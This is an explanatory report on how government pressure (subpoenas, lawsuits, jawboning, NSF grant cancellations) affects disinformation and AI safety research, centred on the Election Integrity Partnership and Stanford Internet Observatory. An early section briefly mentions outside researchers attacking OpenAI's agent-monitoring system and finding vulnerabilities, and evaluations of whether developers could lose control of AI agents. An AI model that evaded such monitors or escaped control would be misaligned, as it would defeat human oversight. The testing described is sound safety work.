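# How government pressure affects the independence of disinformation and AI safety research

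## What is independent safety research, and where can a government press on it?

Independent safety research is the study of a technology's harms by people who do not work for the companies that build it. One large branch is disinformation research, which examines false or manipulated content online, who spreads it and what effects it has. Researchers say "misinformation" when they do not want to imply an intent to deceive. A newer branch, AI safety research, aims to test for, understand and reduce the harms that AI systems may cause, from misuse by criminals to a loss of human control over the systems. AI companies do much of this research themselves, so only part of it is independent.

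Governments fund some of this research, regulate the companies it studies, and can investigate the researchers. They often have good reasons to use these powers, but an official can also use them to punish an unwelcome finding. Legitimate and punitive uses may look alike from the outside.

### Who does the work, and what they need

Disinformation researchers work at universities, fact-checking non-profits, investigative newsrooms and companies that rate news sites for reliability. They analyse posts, look for automated accounts, trace coordinated harassment and map influence networks around elections, wars or public health, according to Ben Shultz in *Defending Europe's disinformation researchers* (2025), published by the Berlin internet research institute HIIG. Shultz works for an organisation that defends such researchers. They usually publish their findings in a report or journal article.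 Laura Edelson's team at New York University found that extreme, false content on Facebook drew more engagement than accurate posts. Some groups also alerted platforms to posts that broke the platforms' rules, which in the United States drew them into a fight over censorship. The best-known of the American groups, the Stanford Internet Observatory, closed after congressional subpoenas and lawsuits.

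In AI safety, outside researchers typically test models. METR, a non-profit, measures what AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves) can do and assesses whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. In 2026 METR published evaluations of new models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and reviews of Anthropic's reports on its own risks. A METR staff member and a colleague from Redwood Research also spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

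Government bodies run similar tests. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that the American AI safety institute, then called CAISI, and its British counterpart examined GPT-5 for OpenAI. No outside evaluator had continuous access for more than three weeks. More than a dozen countries now have such institutes. One reason for them, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, is their access to national security information that the companies lack. Even so, Brundage and co-authors (2026) judge that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or the food supply.

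Independent safety research needs money, staff, access to data or models, and freedom to publish. METR is funded mainly by donations, and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It takes no money from AI companies, but they give it free model access worth a significant amount. Its donors include Britain's AI Security Institute, and it earns a small income from a contract with the European AI Office. So even a well-funded evaluator depends a little on governments and a good deal on the companies it evaluates.

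The Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *New CITR report on The State of Independent Technology Research* summarises a 2025 survey in which 85% of respondents named funding as their most significant challenge, 60% met barriers to essential data, and nearly 70% reported threats to their safety or security. The Coalition campaigns for the people it surveyed. The survey suggests that the field is under strain, but it is poor evidence of who is causing it, because the figure for threats does not distinguish those made by politicians from those made by companies or strangers.

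### What independence consists of

Researchers are independent when they can choose their questions, get data or models, publish their findings and work with others without a funder, regulator or company deciding the outcome. A project can have some of these freedoms but not others.

Meta's study of its own effect on the 2020 US election is a simple case. Two professors, Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, led the outside team and picked its other 15 members. Meta said it had no authority to restrict the findings, but Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* recounts that the company was closely involved in choosing the questions and methods. The academics therefore kept control over publication but lost some control over what to study. Michael Wagner, the professor assigned to observe the collaboration, thought the work was rigorous and trustworthy.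 He still called the arrangement "independence by permission" in Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, and did not want it copied.

The loss can affect the result. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding from the election studies that people who left the platform voted for Trump 2.6% less. The raw p-value, the chance of a difference at least that large if leaving had no effect, was 0.015, well under the usual threshold of 0.05. After a correction for the number of outcomes tested, it rose to 0.076, and the study team reported no significant effect. Such corrections are sound practice, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues object that Meta's own researchers had used looser standards when they looked for benefits, accepting any p-value under 0.1 in one paper on well-being.

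AI evaluators negotiate over the same freedoms in their contracts. When METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's tests of whether a malicious actor could retrain an open model for dangerous uses, OpenAI set a narrow scope and had the right to approve the published summary. METR had better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and had no veto over the report. But they could redact their own non-public information or withdraw without outsiders knowing. METR also admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected some of its judgment calls.

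In each of these cases a company set the limits. A government can reach the same freedoms by other routes.

### Seven levers

| Lever | What the government can do | How it reaches the researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Research money | Refuse, end or attach conditions to grants | Directly, or through a university that fears for its other grants |
| Demands for information | Issue subpoenas or civil investigative demands, which are compulsory requests that a US agency can make before it brings any case | Directly, or through the university or company that holds the records |
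| Enforcement and tax status | Open a case, or question a charity's tax exemption | Directly, or through donors and clients who want no part in the case |
| Borders | Refuse a visa or threaten deportation | Directly, for foreign staff and their families |
| Rules on access to data and models | Require companies to open their systems, or let them refuse | Through the platform or AI developer |
| Control of public institutes | Appoint the head, change the mandate, hold back a report | Through the researcher's own employer |
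| Public denunciation | Name a person or group as a censor or a threat | Directly, through reputation and harassment, and through nervous funders |

A government can apply most of these levers through an intermediary, which often has less reason to resist than the researcher does. A university, for example, weighs one small research centre against all of its federal funding. Academic journals are cautious too. *6 principles for independent research in a digital world* (Lancieri, Peukert and Tucker, 2026) describes editors who avoid papers built on contested data because they fear legal trouble. (Tucker also co-led the Meta study. One of the six principles is that firms must not be able to block or vet findings.) Even lawsuits and inquiries that come to nothing take up the researcher's time and money, as HIIG notes.

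### Jawboning, the chilling effect and state action

Jawboning now mostly means informal government pressure on a private party, particularly a social media company, to restrict speech that the government could not lawfully restrict itself. *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning* (Lakier, 2026) traces the word to the early 1960s, when critics accused President Kennedy of jawboning because he threatened steel companies with antitrust investigations and the loss of Pentagon contracts to hold down prices.

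Some of this pressure is ordinary politics. Voters elect officials to hold views and argue for them, and a minister who calls a platform reckless is not censoring it. But in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the US Supreme Court found that a Rhode Island commission's pressure on book distributors amounted to a system of informal censorship. The commission had been sending distributors lists of titles it found objectionable. It could not ban books, but it reminded distributors that it could recommend prosecutions, and police officers later visited them to check what they had done. In *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024), the Court ruled unanimously that officials may criticise a view as forcefully as they like but may not coerce third parties into punishing or suppressing it.

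Legal analysts disagree about how much Vullo changed. Lakier reads it as a categorical ban on officials intentionally using threats or promised benefits to get around the First Amendment, even if the threat is small or fails. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) is more cautious, holding that courts must still look at the facts of each case, including the official's tone and regulatory power, whether the listener perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned adverse consequences. Lakier's reading gives researchers more protection, but lower courts have not had long to choose between the two.

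Critics of disinformation researchers see them as a channel for the Biden administration's jawboning of platforms, and President Trump's executive order of 20 January 2025 promised to end what it described as years of such censorship. Researchers now accuse the Trump administration of jawboning universities. ICLE's *The New Jawboning* (2026), from a law and economics think tank, also criticizes the administration. It accepts that the order professed a commitment to free speech but argues that the administration went on to jawbone through its own regulators. Lakier thinks the Biden-era campaign was a real threat to free speech, though no more effective than earlier ones. She also thinks no administration has used financial and regulatory threats against private institutions as aggressively as the present one. Jawboning mostly happens in private, so any count of it is uncertain. Calvert (2026),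 in *The JAWBONE Act*, contrasts it with a statute, which everyone can read and a court can promptly review.

A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful speech or research because they fear punishment, whether or not it comes. American courts treat it as a harm in its own right, so a threat can violate the First Amendment before anyone carries it out. A chilling effect is hard to prove because there is little evidence of studies that nobody started.

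These protections apply only against the state because, under the state action doctrine, the First Amendment binds governments and not private companies. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts and data access of Edelson's team, which prompted the founding of the Coalition for Independent Technology Research (2022). Whatever else was wrong with that, Facebook could not have violated the team's First Amendment rights by acting on its own. Platforms also have their own speech rights when they decide what to carry, as AEI's *Online Platforms and the Wall of Separation Between Government and Private Action* stresses. If an official had coerced Facebook into cutting the team off, the researchers might have had a case against the official.

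*First Amendment Leading Case* (*Harvard Law Review*, 2019) summarises three situations in which a private body can count as the state: the government compels the act, the government is entwined with the body in carrying out its functions, or the government has delegated a public function to it. The doctrine also matters to the critics' case, because anyone who sues a university research group for violating the First Amendment has to show that the group acted as an arm of the government.

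### Rights against the state and rights against platforms

American researchers rely mainly on rights against the state. They can resist an official who punishes them for a conclusion, but they have no general right to a platform's data. A Senate bill, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, would create that right for projects that the National Science Foundation approves. Its sponsors reintroduced it in January 2026, and Congress has not passed it.

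European researchers also have rights to free expression, and in the EU they have statutory rights against companies. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on the duties of online platforms, researchers vetted by a national regulator can obtain non-public data from the largest platforms to study systemic risks in the EU. The law expands researchers' access, but it also gives a public authority a say in who can get the data.

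Protection from abusive lawsuits is less consistent. Most US states have laws against SLAPPs, which are suits brought mainly to burden a critic with cost and delay. The EU has a directive on cross-border cases, which Lancieri and colleagues overlook when they write that it has no direct equivalent to these laws. In 2025, HIIG was urging member states to put the directive into national law faster. People who test AI models have less legal protection. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* explains that they lacked the protections that people who look for flaws in ordinary software have, which is why more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter in March 2024 asking for a safe harbour.

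### Telling oversight from retaliation

Companies can also withhold data, choose whom they fund and threaten to sue, so any case study must first establish who acted. A platform closing a data feed to save money is not government pressure. Official action is not improper in itself, either. An agency that pays for research must check how researchers spent the money, and a legislature may ask whether officials used a research group to get lawful posts removed.

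Four tests help: the reason officials give, the timing, whether they treat similar people alike, and the legal basis. The Vullo case shows how these tests work and how their results can conflict. Maria Vullo headed New York's financial regulator. The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, offered its members insurance through companies she regulated. The NRA accused her of using those companies to silence it.

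Vullo's investigation had a strong legal basis. One policy broke New York law by covering intentional criminal acts, and the insurers admitted violations and paid millions of dollars in fines. Yet they also agreed never to provide NRA-endorsed insurance programmes again, even lawful ones. The investigation began in October 2017, four months before the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, so the shooting cannot have prompted it, but the meeting at the centre of the case took place 13 days after the shooting. Vullo's public letters to insurers gave reputational risk as the reason for reviewing their ties to the NRA, while in that private meeting, according to the complaint, she said she wanted to weaken the group. The most damaging allegation was that she enforced the law selectively. Other bodies, including the New York State Bar Association, allegedly offered similar policies, and Vullo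 allegedly told Lloyd's of London that the regulator would overlook other infractions if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups.

The U.S. Supreme Court held that the admitted illegality did not protect Vullo from the claim. The Court had to assume that the allegations were true, and no trial had tested them. After the case returned to the lower court, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit (2025) found that Vullo had qualified immunity, which shields officials from damages unless earlier law had clearly established that their conduct was unlawful. The NRA therefore lost its claim for damages, even though it had won on the principle in the Supreme Court.

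The same questions apply to a research grant or a visa. A new government may stop funding a whole line of research because it has other priorities. That shrinks the field, but it is different from cancelling only the grants whose holders reached conclusions the government dislikes. Even when a project's accounts contain a real fault, the government may be retaliating if auditors let the same fault pass in other projects. Outsiders need to know how other grantees were treated to tell the difference, and agencies seldom volunteer that information.

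## Why did American disinformation research come to be called censorship?

In autumn 2020, a group of American researchers tracked false claims about the presidential election and reported some of the posts to the platforms. They published a detailed account a few months later. By 2023 a congressional committee was treating the same work as evidence of a censorship scheme, and in 2025 that view became federal policy. The researchers and their critics agree on much of what happened, but disagree mainly about whether the researchers were speaking for themselves or acting for the government.

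### What the Election Integrity Partnership did

The idea for the Election Integrity Partnership came from four students whom the Stanford Internet Observatory had funded as volunteer interns at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that helps protect election systems. *The Long Fuse* (2021), the partnership's report, says that no federal agency was responsible for correcting false claims about voting. Claims that started inside the United States were especially hard to address because the First Amendment would probably rule out action by law enforcement. After consulting CISA, the Observatory formed the partnership on 26 July 2020, 100 days before the election, with the University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public, the social media analysis company Graphika, and the Digital Forensic Research Lab at the Atlantic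 Council, a think tank.

About 120 analysts, many of them students, worked in four-hour shifts. They looked for false information about how to vote, content that frightened or deterred voters, encouragement to commit fraud, and unsupported claims that the result was illegitimate. Claims about the candidates were out of scope, so the partnership had no part in the dispute over how platforms treated stories about Hunter Biden's laptop, although critics often mention the two together.

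Each suspected falsehood became a "ticket" in Jira, a commercial task-tracking program. A junior analyst archived the posts, looked for an existing fact-check and estimated how far the claim had spread. A senior analyst then traced its origin and checked for coordination or foreign involvement. A manager then decided whether to publish something, keep watching or alert someone outside the project. If a post seemed to break a platform's published rules, the analyst or manager "tagged" the platform so that its staff could read and reply to the ticket. Researchers, government partners and platform staff all commented on a ticket about Sharpiegate, the false claim that poll workers were handing out felt-tip pens to spoil ballots.

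### How many posts it flagged

The partnership processed 639 tickets within its scope, and 72% concerned attempts to delegitimise the election. It tagged an outside organisation in 363 of the 639, most often Twitter (220) and Facebook (158). On 7 December 2020 the researchers ran a program over the 4,832 web addresses in the tickets to check what action five platforms had taken. They found no visible action on 65%. Platforms had labelled 21% and put 1% behind a warning, and 13% were no longer available.

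The program could not distinguish posts deleted by a platform from posts deleted by the user, so platforms had removed at most 13%, or roughly 630 addresses, as of that date. It also could not detect when a platform quietly showed a post to fewer people, so platforms may have acted on more than 35% of posts in total.

The researchers collected 21.9 million tweets to study how the claims had spread. They found most of them by keyword search, and the collection included tweets that debunked the claims. Critics have often used this far larger number, and the journalist Matt Taibbi and others wrongly alleged that the partnership had censored 22 million tweets. They made the allegation in the Twitter Files, a series of articles based on internal emails that Twitter opened to selected writers from late 2022.

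Defenders of the research cite a much smaller number. Jankowicz, who now runs a non-profit that studies disinformation, told a UK parliamentary committee in December 2025 that the partnership identified only 2,890 tweets as breaking Twitter's terms, about 0.013% of those it examined, and that Twitter took no action on nearly two-thirds of them (*Written evidence submitted by Nina Jankowicz*). Her source, the Stanford Internet Observatory's March 2023 fact sheet *Background on the SIO's Projects on Social Media*, gives the figure of 2,890 but calls the tweets potential violations and does not give the share on which Twitter took no action. The partnership reported a figure of 65% for five platforms combined. Nearly two-thirds is plausible for Twitter alone, but the published figures do not establish it.

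The tiny percentage is also a poor measure of influence. Researchers usually listed a few examples in a ticket and left the platform to look for more, and a platform that acted on one popular tweet could affect many readers. The tweets named in the tickets they later analysed, together with retweets, quotations and replies, came to about 5.9 million.

### The Virality Project

The Stanford Internet Observatory also started the *Virality Project* in 2020 to study disinformation about COVID-19. In 2021 the project concentrated on rumours about vaccines and sent weekly briefings to health officials, journalists and anyone else who signed up. Renée DiResta, who was the Observatory's research manager and helped lead the project, writes in *The Many Lies of Andrew Lowenthal* that the team sometimes flagged posts that seemed to break platform rules, and that the platforms usually labelled them or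 did nothing.

The best-known dispute concerns an email of 17 March 2021. Student researchers sent platforms a list of the kinds of vaccine content they were tracking, including true stories that could make people hesitant to get vaccinated, and asked which kinds the platforms wanted to hear about. Taibbi and Andrew Lowenthal, who worked with him on the Twitter Files, published part of the email and presented it as a demand that Twitter treat such stories as misinformation. DiResta has since published the whole email and Twitter's reply. She is right that the students asked a question and did not make a demand, and that Twitter's reply did not mention true stories. But the email still shows researchers offering to alert a company to true stories because of the effect they might have on readers.

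The project's treatment of Martin Kulldorff is similar. Kulldorff, then a professor at Harvard Medical School, tweeted in March 2021 that children and people who had already had COVID-19 did not need the vaccine. Students flagged the tweet, and Twitter added a warning label but left it up. Lowenthal has said that the project got Kulldorff suspended. But according to DiResta, Kulldorff stated in his own sworn declaration that the suspension came months later, over a different tweet. The project did, however, prompt the label on an expert's opinion about vaccine policy, which is very different from a false polling date.

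### The critics' case and the researchers' replies

Critics argue that the government used a private group to do what the First Amendment forbids it to do itself. Much of their evidence comes from the partnership's own report, which describes a gap in federal authority and a private effort to fill it. Government partners could file tickets, and some came from the State Department's Global Engagement Center, which countered foreign propaganda. Another 16% came from the Center for Internet Security, a non-profit that gathered complaints from state and local election officials with help from a CISA task force. Some students worked for both CISA and the partnership. Terry Doughty, the federal judge who heard the main lawsuit, concluded in 2023 that CISA and the partnership were completely intertwined.

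The Election Integrity Partnership replies that a Trump appointee ran CISA at the time and that the administration's lawyers approved the relationship. It also says that CISA sent it no examples of misinformation, that it sent platforms no reports on CISA's behalf, and that its own analysts found 79% of the incidents. Its leaders judged outside tips the same way as their own. All this makes it hard to see the partnership as an instrument of CISA, but the denial covers only that agency. The Global Engagement Center was also a federal body, and the First Amendment also binds the state and local officials whose complaints about citizens' posts reached platforms through the partnership.

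These contacts were also clearly useful. In October 2020 the NAACP, a civil rights group, forwarded threatening emails that appeared to come from the Proud Boys, a far-right group. The partnership's analysts showed that a related video of supposed election hacking was fake and sent their findings to CISA, which passed them to the FBI. The government soon announced that the campaign had come from Iran. A rule that kept researchers and officials apart would have made this harder.

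Critics also complained that the partnership mixed research with flagging. It listed reports of rule violations to platforms among its planned outputs, alongside blog posts and datasets, and credited itself with helping to strengthen the platforms' rules on election content. It therefore took part in moderation as well as studying it. In November 2023 the House Judiciary Committee published ticket data along with its report *The Weaponization of 'Disinformation' Pseudo-experts and Bureaucrats*, and in some of those tickets analysts recommend that platforms label or remove posts. The Stanford Internet Observatory was therefore wrong when it answered in 2023 that the partnership only informed platforms of violations and never recommended what to do about them.

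Jankowicz argues more convincingly that such recommendations are lawful. Researchers have a First Amendment right to tell a company what they think of a post, and the company can enforce its own terms as it likes. The platforms took no action on most of the reported addresses, which suggests that they did not treat the reports as orders. Critics can still say that a company might give extra weight to a complaint from a group with federal connections, and how often the platforms acted is not enough to show whether they did so.

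The Observatory says that its only government funder was the National Science Foundation (NSF), which awarded it a $748,437 grant in 2021, and that no government money paid for its work on the 2020 election or for the Virality Project. But *The Long Fuse* acknowledges that existing NSF grants partly supported the University of Washington researchers who contributed to the partnership, and the partnership accepts that an older NSF grant paid for some of the later analysis. In August 2021 the NSF awarded the two universities a combined $3 million for further research. Critics call this a reward for censorship. The partnership says that outside experts reviewed the application and that it won on its merits. There is no sign that the NSF chose any post for flagging. Still, taxpayers who object to moderation had some reason to object to paying for this research, even if nobody broke the law.

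The critics have a stronger case when they point to posts that were true or arguable. Analysts found an outside fact-check for only about 42% of the tickets in scope, and 49% of tickets involved an exaggerated issue. Deciding whether someone has exaggerated a real event takes judgement, and political sympathies can affect that judgement. One ticket in the partnership's own report concerned well-meant advice on Facebook about marks on ballots, which was right in some states and wrong in others. The analysts, applying the platforms' policies, alerted Facebook and Twitter. The advice could have confused voters, but the people who shared it were not running a disinformation campaign.

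Conservatives add that the flagging fell mostly on their side. The partnership agrees, and says this is because most of the false claims spread there. In its Twitter data, influential right-leaning accounts received 17.8 million retweets in the incidents it studied, against 1.9 million for left-leaning ones, and many of the left-leaning tweets were fact-checks. The partnership also invited both national party committees to submit reports. The Republicans did not reply, and the Democrats sent four. The invitations are fair evidence that it was open to reports from both parties. The retweet figures are weaker evidence that its flagging was balanced, because its own researchers chose which incidents to study.

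### Subpoenas, lawsuits and the Stanford Internet Observatory

Jankowicz traces the public campaign to April 2022, when the Department of Homeland Security announced a Disinformation Governance Board that she would lead. Critics called it a "Ministry of Truth", and the department soon shut it down. Taibbi later claimed that the partnership had filled the gap the board left, though the partnership was formed two years before the board.

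Republicans took control of the House of Representatives in January 2023 and set up a subcommittee, led by Representative Jim Jordan, on the "weaponization" of the federal government. The subcommittee demanded documents from several research groups, subpoenaed Stanford in April and obtained the tickets after threatening the university with contempt. Its final report was 17,019 pages long, according to Fox News' *House Weaponization panel releases 17,000-page report exposing 'two-tiered system of government'* (2024).

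The inquiry had a legitimate purpose, and its subpoena produced the comments that disproved the Observatory's denial about recommendations. But the partnership had disclosed in 2021 CISA's role, the ticket system and the action rates, so the programme the subcommittee was investigating was not secret. DiResta says that company executives repeatedly testified that the Virality Project had not pressured them, and that officials described little or no contact with it beyond its public briefings.

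Private plaintiffs sued as well. Wikipedia's *Stanford Internet Observatory* describes a Louisiana suit against the Observatory and other researchers that aimed to bring down a "censorship-industrial complex", and a Texas suit in which anti-vaccine advocates alleged mass censorship of their posts. Because the University of Washington is a public institution, it also had to answer requests under state public records law for its researchers' emails. Members of the partnership, including students, received threatening messages.

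By June 2024 the Observatory's founding director, Alex Stamos, had stepped down and DiResta had left, and the newsletter Platformer reported that Stanford was dismantling it. Stanford denied that it had done so because of outside pressure. It said the work would continue under new leadership but that the founding grants were running out. Around the same time, it said that lawsuits and congressional investigations were chilling legitimate research at Stanford and elsewhere. DiResta, however, says Stanford shut the Observatory down in response to the allegations and lawsuits, ending its work on child safety and foreign interference as well as elections.

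These accounts overlap, because a research centre under subpoena is harder to fund, and a university has less reason to seek new donors for a centre that brings legal bills. The timing supports DiResta's account, but nobody has published the internal decisions that would show how much the pressure mattered compared with the expiring grants. The partnership did not return for the 2024 election.

### What the courts decided

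Missouri and Louisiana sued the Biden administration in May 2022, and several individuals joined them, including Kulldorff and the health economist Jay Bhattacharya. They alleged that officials had used threats and close cooperation to make platforms suppress posts about COVID-19 and elections. They also alleged that CISA had worked through the Stanford groups, although no research group was a defendant.

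In July 2023 Judge Doughty issued a preliminary injunction against many officials and agencies. One clause barred them from working with the Election Integrity Partnership, the Virality Project or the Observatory to get protected speech removed. The appeals court upheld a narrower injunction against pressure on platforms but struck down that clause, partly because it might infringe the researchers' First Amendment rights.

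In June 2024, the Supreme Court voted six to three in *Murthy v. Missouri* to reverse what remained of the lower courts' order. It decided only that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring the case. To get an order against future conduct, a plaintiff must show a real risk of future harm that the defendant is likely to cause and the court can prevent. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the majority, required evidence that a particular official had pressed a particular platform about a topic before that platform restricted a plaintiff's posts on it. The plaintiffs mostly lacked such evidence. Platforms had begun restricting similar content before many of the contacts and had their own reasons to do so, and by 2022 officials were contacting them less often.

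The Court also said that some of Doughty's factual findings appeared to be clearly wrong. But it did not decide whether the Biden administration had violated the First Amendment, or when a research group that passes on officials' complaints becomes an arm of the state. DiResta cites the case as one where the censorship theory failed under scrutiny, which overstates a ruling on standing. The Louisiana Attorney General's *Victory for free speech in Louisiana!* relies instead on the three dissenting justices, who called the officials' conduct "blatantly unconstitutional" but were outvoted.

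### From accusation to policy

Seven months later, on 20 January 2025, President Trump issued an executive order, *Restoring Freedom of Speech and Ending Federal Censorship*, that treats the question the Court had left open as settled. It states as fact that the previous administration censored Americans by coercing platforms, under the guise of fighting misinformation. It forbids federal employees to take part in unconstitutional restrictions on speech and agencies to spend money on them. It also directs the attorney general to investigate the government's conduct over the previous four years and recommend remedies.

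Most of the order's text repeats existing law, and it names no researcher. The order matters because it adopts a history in which "misinformation" was a cover for censorship. An official who accepts that history can regard a grant to study misinformation as money for censorship, even if the grantee never contacted a platform. The administration later canceled research grants and restricted visas on similar grounds, and the House Judiciary Committee's *New Report Exposes European Commission Decade-Long Campaign to Censor American Speech* (2026) extended the argument abroad.

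The four-year period left out the partnership's work in 2020, during Trump's first term. A presidential memorandum of April 2025 included that year by ordering a review of six years of CISA's activities. It accused Chris Krebs, whom Trump had appointed to run the agency, of suppressing conservative views.

After the change of government, the defendants in the lawsuit agreed with the plaintiffs about what had happened. According to the Free Speech Center's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)*, the Justice Department accepted a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce, in March 2026. The decree bars the Surgeon General, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and CISA from threatening social media companies with punishment to make them suppress protected speech, and from unilaterally directing or vetoing the companies' moderation decisions.

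The decree is narrower than the celebrations suggested. Particle News reports that it lasts ten years and covers five platforms. It protects only the accounts of the individual plaintiffs and the official accounts of the two states. Agencies may still share information with platforms and call a post wrong if they do not attach a threat. These terms do not stop researchers from reporting posts.

The government admitted no wrongdoing in the Missouri v. Biden settlement, as Particle News notes, and the case never went to trial. Yet *Schmitt Celebrates Historic First Amendment Victory in Landmark Missouri V. Biden Case* (Office of Senator Eric Schmitt, 2026) announced that the settlement "concludes" that the government censored Americans. Schmitt had brought the case as Missouri's attorney general. A White House spokesman also told The Daily Signal that the Biden administration's pressure on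 platforms was one of its "most egregious acts of corruption". The Justice Department (2026) took the same position in May when it settled a suit by the journalist Alex Berenson, whom Twitter had banned in 2021. In both cases the government already agreed with the plaintiffs' account of events, so the settlements did not test whether that account was correct.

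## What has the United States government done with research money?

The executive order of January 2025 affected researchers only once agencies acted on it. The most important agency was the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the scientific research at American universities. In April 2025, it began cancelling existing grants, including grants to study misinformation.

### How the foundation awards a grant and how it ends one

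A researcher applies to the NSF through a university, which is the legal recipient of any grant. NSF staff send the proposal to outside experts, mostly other academics, who judge its intellectual merit and its "broader impacts", meaning its benefits to society. An NSF programme officer weighs their advice and recommends whether to fund the project. Applicants could show broader impacts by, for example, helping under-represented groups into science, a goal that Congress has required the NSF to pursue since the 1980s, according to Education Week (2025). The NSF has recently cut the number of reviewers per proposal from three to two, according to *NSF in June 2026*, a post on a grant-software company's blog (Griffin, 2026).

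Until August 2020, federal guidance let an agency end a grant unilaterally only if the recipient had broken its terms. The Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that writes the common rules for federal grants, widened that power during Trump's first term, and the Biden administration kept the wider version in 2024. Agencies may now end a grant that "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities". The NSF has included such a clause in its grant conditions since at least November 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service (CRS) in *The Uniform Grants Regulation* (2026), but it never updated its own 2014 regulation. CRS suggests that a court might read that regulation as adopting only the older guidance, under which a change of priorities would not be enough to end a grant. The NSF could respond that its grant conditions are enough by themselves.

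### The cancellations

The NSF announced new priorities on 18 April 2025. According to Nextgov/FCW's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* (2025), its director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, said the agency would no longer support research aimed at combating misinformation, disinformation or "malinformation" (true material presented misleadingly) if someone could use the work to restrict what Americans have a constitutional right to say. The trade site MeriTalk reported that the agency described the change as part of its regular duty to review priorities within the policies of the administration and Congress. *'Misinformation' Researchers Are Losing It After Trump Admin Cuts More Funding*, published by the Daily Caller News Foundation, an outlet sympathetic to the cuts, links the policy directly to the January executive order.

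More cancellations followed each Friday. By mid-May the NSF had ended more than 1,400 grants, together worth over $1 billion, according to two researchers' list reported in the New York Times (Myers, 2025, *Trump Administration Cancels Scores of Grants to Study Online Misinformation*). Most of the grants concerned diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and scores concerned online content, so disinformation research was a small part of the total. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) cancelled at least a dozen more projects on misinformation or conspiracy theories, including studies of how these undercut treatment for cancer and HIV.

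*DOGE Terminated 1,752 NSF Grants Worth $1.4 Billion* (Griffin, 2026) gives a later and higher count, but from a weaker source. According to the independent tracker Grant Witness (2026), which found 19 new terminations in April and May 2026, the NSF has not updated its public list since June 2025. Public records also leave out grants that an agency has suspended but not formally ended.

Many of the projects were only partly finished. Lisa Fazio, a psychologist at Vanderbilt University, lost a grant to study how repeating a lie reinforces it. Marshall Van Alstyne's team at Boston University lost one for research on encouraging social media users to check the sources of their posts. Casey Fiesler's grant for work on teaching people about AI ended more than a year early. Fiesler received no official explanation but suspected that the word "misinformation" in the project's summary was the reason,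 The Spokesman-Review reported. According to Griffin's figures, the foundation's social science directorate lost 320 grants worth $91 million, an average of about $284,000 each.

The government can stop funding a tool before the tool has silenced anyone. Some NSF money had also supported researchers who reported posts to platforms, as the dispute over the Election Integrity Partnership showed. But the cuts went far beyond such work. The Times found no call to censor content in the grant summaries it reviewed, and studying why people believe repeated lies does not remove anyone's posts. Eric Wustrow, a computer engineer at the University of Colorado Boulder, lost a grant for work on ways to get around censorship in China.

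Mistakes like that suggest that officials were matching words rather than reading proposals. They could also draw on a list from October 2024, in which Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, named 3,483 "questionable projects" at the NSF, mainly because he thought they promoted DEI or "neo-Marxist" ideas (The New York Times, 2025). Just over half of the grants terminated by early May 2025 were on that list, according to Education Week. In July 2026 agencies that had ended grants at the University of California admitted in signed court statements that they had screened projects with keywords, including terms related to vaccine hesitancy and COVID-19. They also conceded that they had ended none of the grants for breaking its terms, according to *White House admits it used keywords to kill billions worth of California* (Zinshtey, 2026).

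### The White House list

In April 2025, staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting team, turned to the National Science Foundation's grants, according to a Nature report carried by Scientific American. For more than a year, it was unclear how involved the White House itself had been.

In October 2026, messages from the National Science Foundation (NSF) became public after the legal group Democracy Forward obtained them under the Freedom of Information Act. Many are by or about Zachary Terrell, a DOGE affiliate at the foundation. On 19 May 2025 Terrell wrote that the White House had "just sent me a list of misinformation related grants that should be terminated". He acknowledged earlier work on the subject but thought the foundation had not yet ended these grants. Officials redacted the list before releasing the message, and the recipient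 is unknown, according to FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations* (2026). Other messages suggest that Terrell also used a list from the Florida governor's office and recommended ending grants in programmes that Congress had required the NSF to run.

Three months before the records came out, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee that "the White House is not involved in which proposals get funding" at the NSF. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, had asked him about a leaked chart of how the foundation handles funding opportunities. FedScoop's *OSTP's Kratsios denies White House influence over NSF grants decisions* (2026) reports that part of the chart was labeled "Coordination with DOGE and WH take place outside of workflow".

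Representative George Whitesides, another Democrat, said the records showed Kratsios had tried to mislead Congress, "if not outright lie". A White House spokesperson answered that Kratsios had been speaking only for the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which he leads. The spokesperson added that DOGE had given agencies guidance on existing grants in line with the president's order against DEI.

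That answer is weak. Kratsios had said "the White House", not "my office", and an order about diversity programmes does not explain a list of misinformation grants. His better defence is that he was talking about choosing new proposals, whereas Terrell's message concerned existing grants. Even so, the message is good evidence that someone in the White House picked out individual grants by topic. It does not show who that was, which grants were on the list or whether the foundation ended them. Most of the cancellations had already happened.

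The NSF has since become less able to resist such requests. It has had no permanent director since Panchanathan left in April 2025. The administration fired all 22 members of the independent board that oversees the foundation, a dismissed member said in CBS News' *Trump administration fires independent board overseeing National Science Foundation*.

### Does anyone have a right to a grant?

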